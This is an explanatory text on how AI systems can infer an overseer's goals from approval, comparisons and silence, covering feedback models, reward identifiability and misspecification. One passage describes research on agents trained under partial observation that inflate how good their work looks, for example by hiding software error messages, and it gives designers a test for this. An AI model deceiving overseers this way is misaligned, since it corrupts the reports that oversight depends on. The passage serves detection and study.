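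If a dog turns round on the path and walks away from the house, a teacher who signals whether actions are correct says "bad", but a teacher who judges where the dog is says "good", because the dog is still on the path. If the dog takes that "good" to mean it did the right thing, it will conclude that its destination is at the other end of the path.

The 16 had understood the task. When asked beforehand, 11 of them explicitly mentioned getting the dog to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or assuming that dogs think in terms of path and garden. Either way, an agent could learn from their feedback on most steps that gardens are forbidden, but it would need something else, such as the feedback on the final step, to learn that the dog had a destination.

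In the notation of reasons structures, the two groups were reporting on different sets. One approved the best option in each context, and the other approved everything that broke no rule. Overseers of the assistant could differ in the same way. One might approve drafts she would have written herself, while another approves anything he wouldn't be embarrassed to send. Suppose both want short replies and prefer, but don't require, a source. The first rejects a short, unsourced draft and the second approves it. An assistant that interprets their approval the same way will wrongly infer that the first requires both brevity and a source, while the second requires only brevity.

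A designer could test this by showing overseers an action that is allowed but useless, like the backward step on the path or a draft that breaks no rule but doesn't help the customer. Overseers who approve it are probably using approval to mean that an action is permissible.

A learner's initial assumptions can cause a similar mistake. In most of the experiments with real learning programs, a program built on the assumption that rewards belong to tiles learned more slowly than one that started with all policies equally likely. The first program started with a bias toward treating the path as valuable, which its teacher had to correct.

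### Feedback as a message about the overseer

People who receive approval or disapproval also treat it as information. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first, but he comes to like writing that way and continues after he graduates and his mentor stops reading his work. If the praise had been only a reward, he would have stopped when it ended. He took it as information about good writing, which was still true without the praise.

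*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments. People expected a harmless punishment that sent a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easy that message was to infer. Most of these findings concern what people expect of punishment rather than how well it works. But an overseer with these expectations will choose verdicts for their meaning, with little regard for their size.

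A verdict can reveal something about the overseer as well as the action. *What people learn from punishment* reports three experiments with 1,254 people, in which observers inferred both how wrong an act was and what motivated the authority at the same time. MIT's *Learning from punishment* explains that participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's selfishness, bias and concern for justice, before and after seeing the punishment. Their prior beliefs affected how far each rating moved.

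An agent may not be able to tell from a verdict why the overseer gave it. If the overseer rejects every draft that offers a refund, refunds may be against policy, or the overseer may have a monthly target for keeping refunds down. An assistant that assumed the wrong reason would find out when a different overseer took over and the verdicts changed. A designer can find out earlier by asking someone who has no such target to judge the same drafts.

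### Praise that depends on what came before

Experimental evidence also supports the "getting closer" model from the start of this section. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green tiles. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright one avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good one took the shortest permitted route.

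Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, then took the alright route in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that route.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

So the same step tended to earn praise after bad behaviour and criticism otherwise. This is a problem for TAMER and the correctness model, since both assume the verdict on an action doesn't depend on what the agent was doing before.

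The advantage function doesn't fit perfectly either. An "alright" dog that takes its usual route is neither improving nor getting worse, so its advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been comparing its route with the shortest one as well as with its past routes, or losing patience with it. The "alright" and "good" groups didn't differ reliably, and individual responses varied a lot. It is safest to conclude that past behaviour affects feedback, without assuming that people compute advantages.

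An agent that misinterprets praise can learn to stop doing what it was praised for. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once to show approval, but TAMER treated that single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot moved forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour. A robot using COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm.

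An overseer who approves short, unsourced replies in the first week and rejects them in the third may have come to expect more of the assistant, rather than changed the rule. To check, a designer can show the same draft to two groups of overseers, telling one that a weak assistant wrote it and the other that a strong one did. If the approval rates differ, the verdicts depend partly on expectations, and the assistant should record how well it was doing when it received each verdict.

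### Regret and summed reward

Some overseers compare two stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. Designers commonly assume that people favour the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that preferences follow regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best the agent could have done. For a stretch σ in a task without chance or discounting,

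$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from situation $s$ onwards. Advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, and regret compares the stretch with the best possible behaviour.

Suppose each message uses up 1 point of the customer's patience and solving the problem is worth 10 points. In one conversation the problem needs four messages and the assistant uses four, for a total of 6 and a regret of 0. In another, one message would have been enough but the assistant uses two, for a total of 8 and a regret of 1. An overseer who goes by totals prefers the second conversation, while one who goes by regret prefers the first, because the assistant made no mistakes in it.

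If the assistant assumes that the overseer judges conversations by total reward, but the overseer judges them by regret, the assistant has to explain why the overseer preferred the longer conversation. It may conclude that the overseer likes long conversations, and it would then pad its answers to easy questions. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did. A designer can repeat the comparison by teaching overseers a task with a known points system, then showing them pairs like this one, for which the two models predict different preferences.

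### When the overseer says nothing

Most drafts may get no approval or disapproval, so the agent also needs a model of what silence means. TAMER ignores silence because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. Other methods treat silence as a neutral reward of zero.

Silence can be informative, though. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) shows that people give feedback in many different ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mostly punish, and some hardly respond. Suppose an overseer approves 80% of good drafts, rejects 10% of bad ones and otherwise does nothing. Silence then follows 20% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones. If a draft was equally likely to be good or bad, silence raises the probability that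 it was bad to 0.9/(0.2 + 0.9), or 82%. If the overseer instead rejects 80% of bad drafts and approves 10% of good ones, silence raises the probability that the draft was good to 82%. Silence is not evidence either way if the overseer has left the room.

An assistant that took silence as disapproval could stop asking clarifying questions, since users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A designer can estimate what each overseer's silence means by including some drafts of known quality and counting how often the overseer stays silent after good ones and bad ones. Telling overseers how the agent will interpret silence also helps. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told trainers that the agent would treat their silence as either positive or negative. The agent did well only when it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told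 it would.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An overseer can only judge what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model the overseer sees an observation $o$, considers the trajectories ξ that might have produced it, and judges the average:

$$\text{judged value}(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

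Here $B(\xi \mid o)$ is the overseer's belief that ξ is what happened and $G(\xi)$ is its return.

Suppose the overseer wants customers to get working links but never clicks on the links, and believes 98% of them work. Let a working link be worth 1 and a dead one −1. A draft with an ordinary link then looks worth 0.96 to the overseer. If the assistant adds "this page may have moved", the overseer may think the link has only a 50% chance of working, and the draft looks worth 0. When the link is dead, the customer is better off with the warning, but the overseer still prefers the draft without it, and an assistant could learn from this that warnings are bad.

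Lang and colleagues prove conditions under which training on feedback from overseers who can't see everything an agent does leads the agent to make its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation) or to sacrifice real performance to make a good impression (overjustification). One of their examples is an agent that installs software and hides the error messages. The sign of either problem is that approval holds steady or rises while results the overseer can't see get worse, for example when complaints about dead links increase. To test for this, a designer can have overseers judge a sample of drafts twice, first as usual and then after opening every link and reading the logs. If a verdict changes, the original reflected what the overseer believed about the draft rather than its actual quality.

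An agent with a good model of those beliefs could correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines what such a model would have to contain and makes a preliminary proposal that language models adapted to imitate evaluators might supply it. People can do something similar. In *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025), participants who were told only that someone had been praised or blamed drew systematic conclusions about what had happened. An agent already knows what it did, so if it receives blame that would make sense only for a different action, the overseer may have the facts wrong.

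### Verdicts from people with different reasons

All of this assumes one overseer. Chat systems are trained on clicks from many overseers, and designers usually fit a single score to all the clicks. Suppose 60% of the assistant's overseers use the *short* rule and 40% use *sourced*. Everyone approves a short, sourced reply. A short reply without a source gets 60% approval, a long one with a source gets 40%, and a long one without a source gets none. An agent that believes it has a single overseer will infer someone inconsistent who gives brevity a weight of 0.6 and sources 0.4, even though each actual overseer uses only one of the two rules.

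Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard methods of learning from pooled preference comparisons combine them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins against the others. Suppose the same overseers compare three replies: a short one with no source, a long one with a source, and a very long one with a source. The *short* group ranks them in that order, while the *sourced* group ranks the long one first, then the very long one, then the short one.

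| Reply | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no source | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long, sourced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very long, sourced | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long reply gets the highest score, although 60% of overseers prefer the short one to the long one. Without the very long reply in the data, the short one scores highest. An agent looking for a reason behind the score would have to explain why a reply that no overseer ranked first can change which of the other two is better.

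Pooling verdicts from overseers who have different reasons can produce the same overall percentages as carelessness. Having each overseer judge the same draft twice helps separate the two, because careless overseers contradict themselves, while overseers with different reasons disagree with one another but repeat their own verdicts. A designer therefore needs to record who gave each verdict and repeat some of the drafts. When those records don't exist, a designer can use Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that something the agent can't see is affecting the verdicts, which could be a difference between overseers or in the circumstances in which they judged.

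## What approval leaves open even with unlimited data

An agent with the right feedback model and unlimited verdicts may still be unable to recover the overseer's reward function. A new kind of draft would have settled some of the assistant's doubts, but other gaps are harder to close because two different reward functions can produce the same feedback in every case that a given kind of feedback can cover.

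Skalse and colleagues study these gaps by treating a source of feedback as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the feedback it would produce in the long run, such as the best behaviour or a full set of comparisons. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. With unlimited data, the agent can identify the right group but cannot tell which reward function in it is the true one.

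Whether that matters depends on what the agent needs. Let $g$ turn a reward function into the thing the agent is after, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every member of a group gives the same result:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Suppose the agent can't tell whether good replies are worth 1 or 2, with bad replies worth 0 either way. The difference doesn't matter if the agent only has to send the best reply, but it does if the agent has to divide its time between two overseers according to how much each of them cares. More sophisticated analysis won't help, because the feedback would be the same in both cases.

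### How credit can move to the wrong place

In one example, an agent can move from A to B, from B back to A, and from B to a goal. The overseer cares only about reaching the goal, so the step from B to the goal earns 1 and the other two steps earn 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Potential shaping changes these rewards without changing the best behaviour. It gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and sets

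$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. The potential of the goal has to be zero because the task ends there. Let B have a potential of 5 and A a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

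Walking from A to the goal originally returned 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It now returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. But anyone reading the new rewards would think that the overseer wants the agent at B and dislikes the goal. B looks like the reason for the overseer's approval, and it isn't. (Even the correct rewards would not yet amount to a reason, but these point to the wrong place.)

The trick works because the agent collects a bonus on arriving at B and pays it back on leaving. Over a trajectory of $n$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel, so the return changes from $G$ to

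$$G' = G + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the trajectory reaches the goal, $\Phi(s_n)$ is zero, and if it goes on forever, $\gamma^n$ approaches zero. Either way, the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so the change is the same for every policy and the best one stays the best. A dog could get extra biscuits from the trainers by walking in circles, but here walking from A to B and back earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.

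Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proofs, going back to Hotz and Miller in 1993, that behaviour alone does not determine the rewards behind it.

### What each kind of feedback identifies

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of feedback if unlimited data would recover it, either exactly or up to stated changes. The table lists the changes that unlimited data can't rule out, according to Skalse and colleagues. $R$ is the true reward function, and $R'$ is one the agent could mistake for it. $S'$ is the situation that happens to follow an action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situations that could follow.

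| What the agent observes | What stays open | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Everything except which actions are best | For some function $\psi$: $\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\psi(S')] \le \psi(s)$, with equality only for the best actions |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results | $\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$ |
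| Exact scores for complete trajectories | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi(\text{start}) = 0$ |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start | As above, with $\Phi(\text{start}) = k$ |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale, and in some tasks much more | $R' = cR$ with $c > 0$; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero |
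| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | $R' = R$ |

A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including a single step. All of this excludes steps that can't happen or that the agent can't reach, because feedback never covers them. "Noisy" means the person follows the formula Jeon and colleagues use, with a known β.

The top row leaves the most open. The function $\psi$ can give each situation almost any worth, provided the best actions achieve that worth and the others achieve less. On the path from A, someone who always walks to the goal would do the same whether the goal was worth 1 or 100. Narrowing down the reward even this far requires a demonstrator who sometimes takes each of the best actions. If the agent must allow for equally good actions that the demonstrator never takes, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour.

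Someone who chooses noisily reveals more about their rewards. At B, going on to the goal is worth 1, and turning back is worth 0.81 because it puts the goal two steps further away. With β at 1, this gap of 0.19 makes the person go on 55% of the time. If the goal were worth 2, the gap would be 0.38 and they would go on 59% of the time. The agent can therefore learn how much the goal is worth. It still can't rule out the shaped rewards, under which the two options are worth −4 and −4.19 and the gap is again 0.19.

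Most of this ambiguity is harmless for an agent that only wants the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find one exception in the table, noiseless comparisons.

They also prove that two kinds of feedback with different gaps leave less open together than either does alone. For example, knowing the long-run worth of every action rules out potential shaping but not the redistribution of an action's reward among its possible results, while exact scores for complete trajectories rule out that redistribution but not potential shaping. But most kinds of feedback have similar gaps, so adding a second one often won't help much within a single environment.

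### Why noise can reveal more than consistency

It seems odd that an overseer who makes mistakes could be more informative than one who doesn't. The explanation is that, under this feedback model, the number of mistakes depends on how close the options are. If an overseer compares trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ and prefers the first with probability $p$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(G_1 - G_2)$$

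For a given β, a 95% preference therefore indicates a gap about three times as large as a 73% preference does. An overseer who never makes mistakes would pick the better trajectory 100% of the time in both cases, so the agent would learn which trajectory is better but not by how much.

The gap matters whenever an action is a gamble. Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model of preferences, give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. But an overseer who compares outcomes by their rewards and makes no mistakes will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases. The agent therefore can't learn whether to gamble from these comparisons, however many it sees.

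A perfectly consistent overseer can still reveal the answer by judging decisions rather than outcomes. An overseer who judges by regret approves of the gamble when the prize is 11 and disapproves when it is 9, whether or not the agent wins. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret always identify the best policies, with or without noise.

Noisy comparisons of fragments can also reveal more than demonstrations. On the path from A, the agent could ask the overseer to compare stepping to B with stopping at A. An overseer who goes by total reward is indifferent under the original rewards, so the answers split evenly. Under the shaped rewards, the step earns 4.5, and the overseer would prefer it 99% of the time. An even split would therefore show that B is not itself a reason for approval, which no demonstration of walking to the goal could show.

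That benefit depends on the overseer judging fragments by the rewards inside them. Someone who sees the agent arrive at B may well approve because the goal is now one step away. Regret takes this into account. It is a sum of advantages, which Skalse and colleagues show are unaffected by potential shaping. An overseer who compares fragments by regret would therefore give the same answers under both sets of rewards, and the agent would learn no more than it would from noisy demonstrations. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's preferences better than total reward does, so the bottom row of the table probably overstates what an agent can learn from people.

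The bottom row also assumes that overseers compare fragments of different lengths, including one with no steps. If all the fragments are equally long, adding the same number to the reward for every step changes no comparison. Knox and colleagues show the harm this can do in a task that ends at a goal. An agent should reach the goal quickly if the reward is −1 per step, but never reach it if the reward is +1. An overseer comparing equally long fragments by total reward would give identical answers in both cases. Comparisons of single steps also contain no information about the discount factor.

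Unlimited data also have to cover the right cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that comparisons identify differences in reward only where people have made those comparisons.

### Yes-or-no approval

Approval involves no comparison between two trajectories, but the same reasoning applies if the overseer compares each trajectory with a standard. Suppose a reply gets 2 points for being short and 1 for having a source, and the overseer approves any reply whose score $G$ reaches a threshold $c$:

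$$\text{approve } \xi \iff G(\xi) \ge c$$

If the overseer never makes a mistake, the agent can learn only which replies are in the approved set. Any other scores and threshold that produce the same set fit the data equally well.

| Threshold | Short, sourced (3) | Short, no source (2) | Long, sourced (1) | Long, no source (0) | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | approve | reject | reject | reject | *both* |
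| 1.5 | approve | approve | reject | reject | *short* |
| 0.5 | approve | approve | approve | reject | *either* |

An overseer with fixed weights can therefore match three of the four candidate rules, depending on the threshold for approval. With the threshold at 1.5, the assistant will conclude that sources don't matter, although the overseer likes them. This is harmless if the assistant only has to win approval, but if it has to send the best reply, it can't tell which of the approved kinds is best.

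Now suppose the overseer is unsure about replies near the threshold, and that the chance of approval follows the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind the earlier formula for noisy choices:

$$P(\text{approve } \xi) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G(\xi) - c)}}$$

If the overseer rates each kind of reply many times, the agent can estimate this probability, $p(\xi)$, and solve for the score:

$$G(\xi) = c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(\xi)}{1 - p(\xi)}$$

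The agent doesn't know $c$ or $\beta$. Changing $c$ adds a constant to every score, and changing $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. So the agent can recover the returns only up to scale and an additive constant.

With the threshold at 1.5 and β at 1, the approval rates for the four kinds of reply are 82%, 62%, 38% and 18%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Removing the source from a short, sourced reply lowers the log-odds by 1, and making the reply long instead lowers them by 2, so brevity counts twice as much as a source. A stricter overseer with the same weights would approve fewer replies of every kind, but the assistant would still infer the same two-to-one ratio.

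In tasks with several steps, an agent that knows the returns of complete trajectories up to scale and a constant still can't determine the reward function's scale or rule out potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. It can find the best policy in that environment, even when gambles are involved, but it can't tell whether the credit belongs to B.

Approval of single steps is riskier because the unknown constant is added to the reward for every step. Suppose moving between A and B earns a reward of 0 and reaching the goal earns 1. The agent couldn't distinguish these rewards from 1 and 2. With rewards of 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while pacing between A and B forever returns 10.

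All of this depends on the kind of noise. An overseer who presses the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the reply, approves 95% of the replies above the threshold and 5% of those below it. The agent then learns only which replies are above the threshold, as it would if the overseer never slipped. Repeated ratings also add nothing if the overseer remembers the draft and repeats the first answer. And if the ratings come from many people, an approval rate of 62% may mean that they have different reasons, as it did for the overseers split between *short* and *sourced*.

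### What carries over to a new environment

An agent may learn in one environment and act in another, where the same actions have different results. Suppose 90% of the assistant's links work, and a colleague who writes replies by hand must decide whether to include a link without knowing if it works. A working link is worth 1 to the colleague and a dead one 0, so including a link is worth 0.9 on average. An observer who sees only the colleague's choices can learn this average but not the separate values of working and dead links.

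| Reward if the link works | Reward if it is dead | Average if 90% work | Average if 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 3.625 | −23.625 | 0.9 | −10 |

All three rows fit the colleague's behaviour equally well, including the second, which describes someone who wants customers to get dead links. But if the help pages move and only half the links work, each row implies a different course of action.

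Skalse and colleagues prove that this is always possible. Let $\tau_1$ give the probability of each result in the old environment and $\tau_2$ in the new one, and choose any target value $L(s,a)$ for each action in each situation. Then some reward function $R_2$ has the same average as the true one, $R_1$, for every action in the old environment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_1(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_1(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')],$$

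and has exactly the target value wherever the probabilities have changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')] = L(s,a) \quad \text{if } \tau_1(s,a) \ne \tau_2(s,a)$$

The proof uses only school algebra. Each action gives two equations, one for each environment, with at least two unknown rewards. Two different sets of probabilities can't be multiples of each other, because each set adds up to one, so the equations always have a solution.

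The theorem covers any feedback that depends only on the average worth of each action, which includes all the standard models of behaviour. It shows only that the data won't prevent the agent from picking a bad reward function, not that the agent will pick one. The size of the change also matters in practice. If the share of working links fell only from 90% to 89%, getting the average down to −10 would take a reward of about 110 for a working link and −980 for a dead one. An agent that considered extreme rewards unlikely would have good reason to reject that function.

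The result also requires rewards that depend on what happens next. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, each action in a given situation has a single reward, so there is nothing to redistribute. Potential shaping is then the main ambiguity, and this ambiguity can also be reduced. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which rewards that depend only on the situation are identifiable up to a constant.

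Assuming rewards of this simpler form gives the agent a definite answer, but the wrong one if the colleague cares about the result. The agent would infer that the colleague assigns a fixed reward of 0.9 to including a link, and would go on including links after half of them had stopped working. It is better to collect verdicts after the result is known. An overseer who separately judges replies whose links worked and replies whose links failed reveals the two rewards directly. Observing the colleague in several environments can also help.

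Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the negative result. They measure the distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all policies the same way. If the results of actions differ at all in a new environment, then for any behaviour the agent has observed, some pairs of reward functions that fit it are at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in that environment.

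They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose an agent on the path from A has learned the shaped rewards of 4.5, −4 and −5, and then uses a discount factor of 0.8. Walking to the goal returns 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3. Pacing between A and B earns 0.5 on each round trip, for a total return of about 1.39, so the agent never goes to the goal. It would still go under the original rewards. With a potential of 50 at B, a discount factor of 0.89 would be enough to keep it pacing.

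### Goals and irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows how the overseer's goals lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if it has to learn this too. They call the link a planner, $p$, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair that explains it:

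$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. If an overseer approves short replies and rejects long ones, these explanations all fit perfectly:

- The overseer wants short replies and judges them well.
- The overseer wants long replies and always presses the wrong button.
- The overseer wants nothing, and presses the buttons out of habit.
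- The overseer's only goal is to press exactly those buttons in exactly those cases.

More data will not help, even from other environments, because the planner can account for whatever the person does there. An agent that knows nothing about the planner also has no safe policy to fall back on. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

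Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't help here when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any program for a full explanation also produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The "habit" and "only goal" explanations are nearly that short, because each adds a line or two of code to the program for the policy.

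The "wrong button" explanation is a more general problem. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and systematically acts against it. Programs that model these two people differ only by a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

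Critics reply that these arguments show only that the sensible explanation is complicated, not that it is longer than its rivals. Human behaviour is complicated too. If it comes from a brain that has goals and plans how to reach them, then the shortest program for the behaviour may well work through those goals, and the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer. Critics also think the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, since someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists everything that ever happened. Physicists don't give up on simplicity because of this.

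One answer is that physicists can predict events without correctly dividing them into laws and starting conditions, but an agent that wants to serve a person's goals has to separate those goals from the person's mistakes. It is also less clear that a brain has distinct goals than that physics has distinct laws.

The critics seem right that the conjecture is unproved, and a preference for simplicity may do better than Armstrong and Mindermann expect. The argument about minus signs is harder to dismiss. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, so the agent might still strongly favour one version. But that preference would come from how its programming language handles minus signs rather than from anything the person did.

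The agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation can't supply. The drafts example already relied on one, that the overseer pressed the wrong button 5% of the time. If the assistant had considered 5% and 95% equally likely, an approved short reply would have had a probability of one half under both the *short* rule and a rule that favoured long replies, so the approval wouldn't have helped the assistant tell the two rules apart. Asking the overseer doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because saying "I prefer short replies" is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

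People constantly make these assumptions about one another and often agree on the conclusions, so an agent could reasonably start from the same ones. An agent that only needs to predict verdicts can do without them, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

Knowing part of the reason behind a choice makes the rest easier to infer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which researchers can assume the server's reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, which helps them infer what the server believes. The explanation is harder to get right when a relevant factor is left out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport.

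### When the feedback model is slightly wrong

No feedback model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the agent draws bad conclusions. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that assumes a model $f$ when the feedback really comes from a process $g$. The agent finds a reward function that would have produced the feedback under $f$. Skalse and Abate count the inference as sound if this function is always equivalent to the true reward function. Equivalent can mean that the two functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

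If $f$ would be good enough when correct, the inference is sound exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for some } t \text{ such that } t(R) \text{ is always equivalent to } R$$

In other words, the person may depart from the assumed model only by behaving as the model would predict for an equivalent reward function.

The margin for error under this condition depends heavily on the agent's model of the person. An agent that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin. An agent that assumes noisily optimal behaviour, with the formula used earlier, has quite a lot of margin if it only needs to find the best policies. The person may choose in any way that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely. If the agent needs the full ranking of policies, it can be wrong only about β. For example, assuming β is 1 when it is really 3 makes every reward look three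 times as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Both models require exact knowledge of the discount factor and of the results of actions. Suppose an overseer with a discount factor of 0.5 answers the customer's unclear question by guessing, which is worth 0.6, because asking first would be worth only 0.475. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates that asking was worth 0.855. It can explain the guess only by inventing a reason, such as a penalty of at least 0.255 for asking a question. If it settles on a penalty of 0.26, it will ask first when a guess has a 55% chance of success, though the overseer would guess.

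Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake of this kind can lead to an error of at least half their scale. These results cover the worst case, and a small mistake will often cause a smaller error. But they apply to almost any model of behaviour, so a more realistic account of how people choose would not by itself remove the problem.

The agent's estimate of someone's behaviour can also be slightly off, for example because it has seen only a sample. Skalse and Abate show that here too, no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small error in the inferred rewards. Someone who slightly prefers short replies and someone who slightly prefers long ones will both choose almost at random, so a small error in the estimate can reverse the preference the agent infers. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice. An agent can reduce the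 risk by treating approval rates near 50% as evidence of indifference.

With yes-or-no approval, the obvious mistake is to assume that the chance of approval rises with a reply's score along a logistic curve when it follows another shape. If the chance still always rises with the score, the agent will rank the replies correctly but misjudge the gaps between their scores. It can therefore pick the best reply, but it may choose badly when an option could turn out either very good or poor.

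Even the order is unreliable if the curve differs between kinds of reply. An overseer who likes long and short replies equally, but gets tired and rejects some good long ones by mistake, might approve 95% of good short replies and 70% of good long ones. An overseer who prefers short replies could produce the same rates.

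## How quickly each kind of feedback narrows the candidates

An overseer who judges drafts for an hour produces only a few dozen pieces of feedback, so it matters how much each piece rules out. We can work this out for any kind of feedback using the formula Jeon and colleagues use for noisy choices, if we specify what the overseer could have done and the behaviour that each option stands for.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

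Jeon and colleagues use the term "grounding" for the link between an option and the behaviour it stands for. The set of options and the grounding differ from one kind of feedback to the next, but β still measures how reliably the overseer picks the better options.

For approval, the set has two members. Because people judge an agent against what they expected of it, Jeon and colleagues let "good" stand for what the agent did, $\xi_R$, and "bad" for what the overseer had expected, $\xi_{\text{exp}}$:

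$$P(\text{good} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{exp}})}}$$

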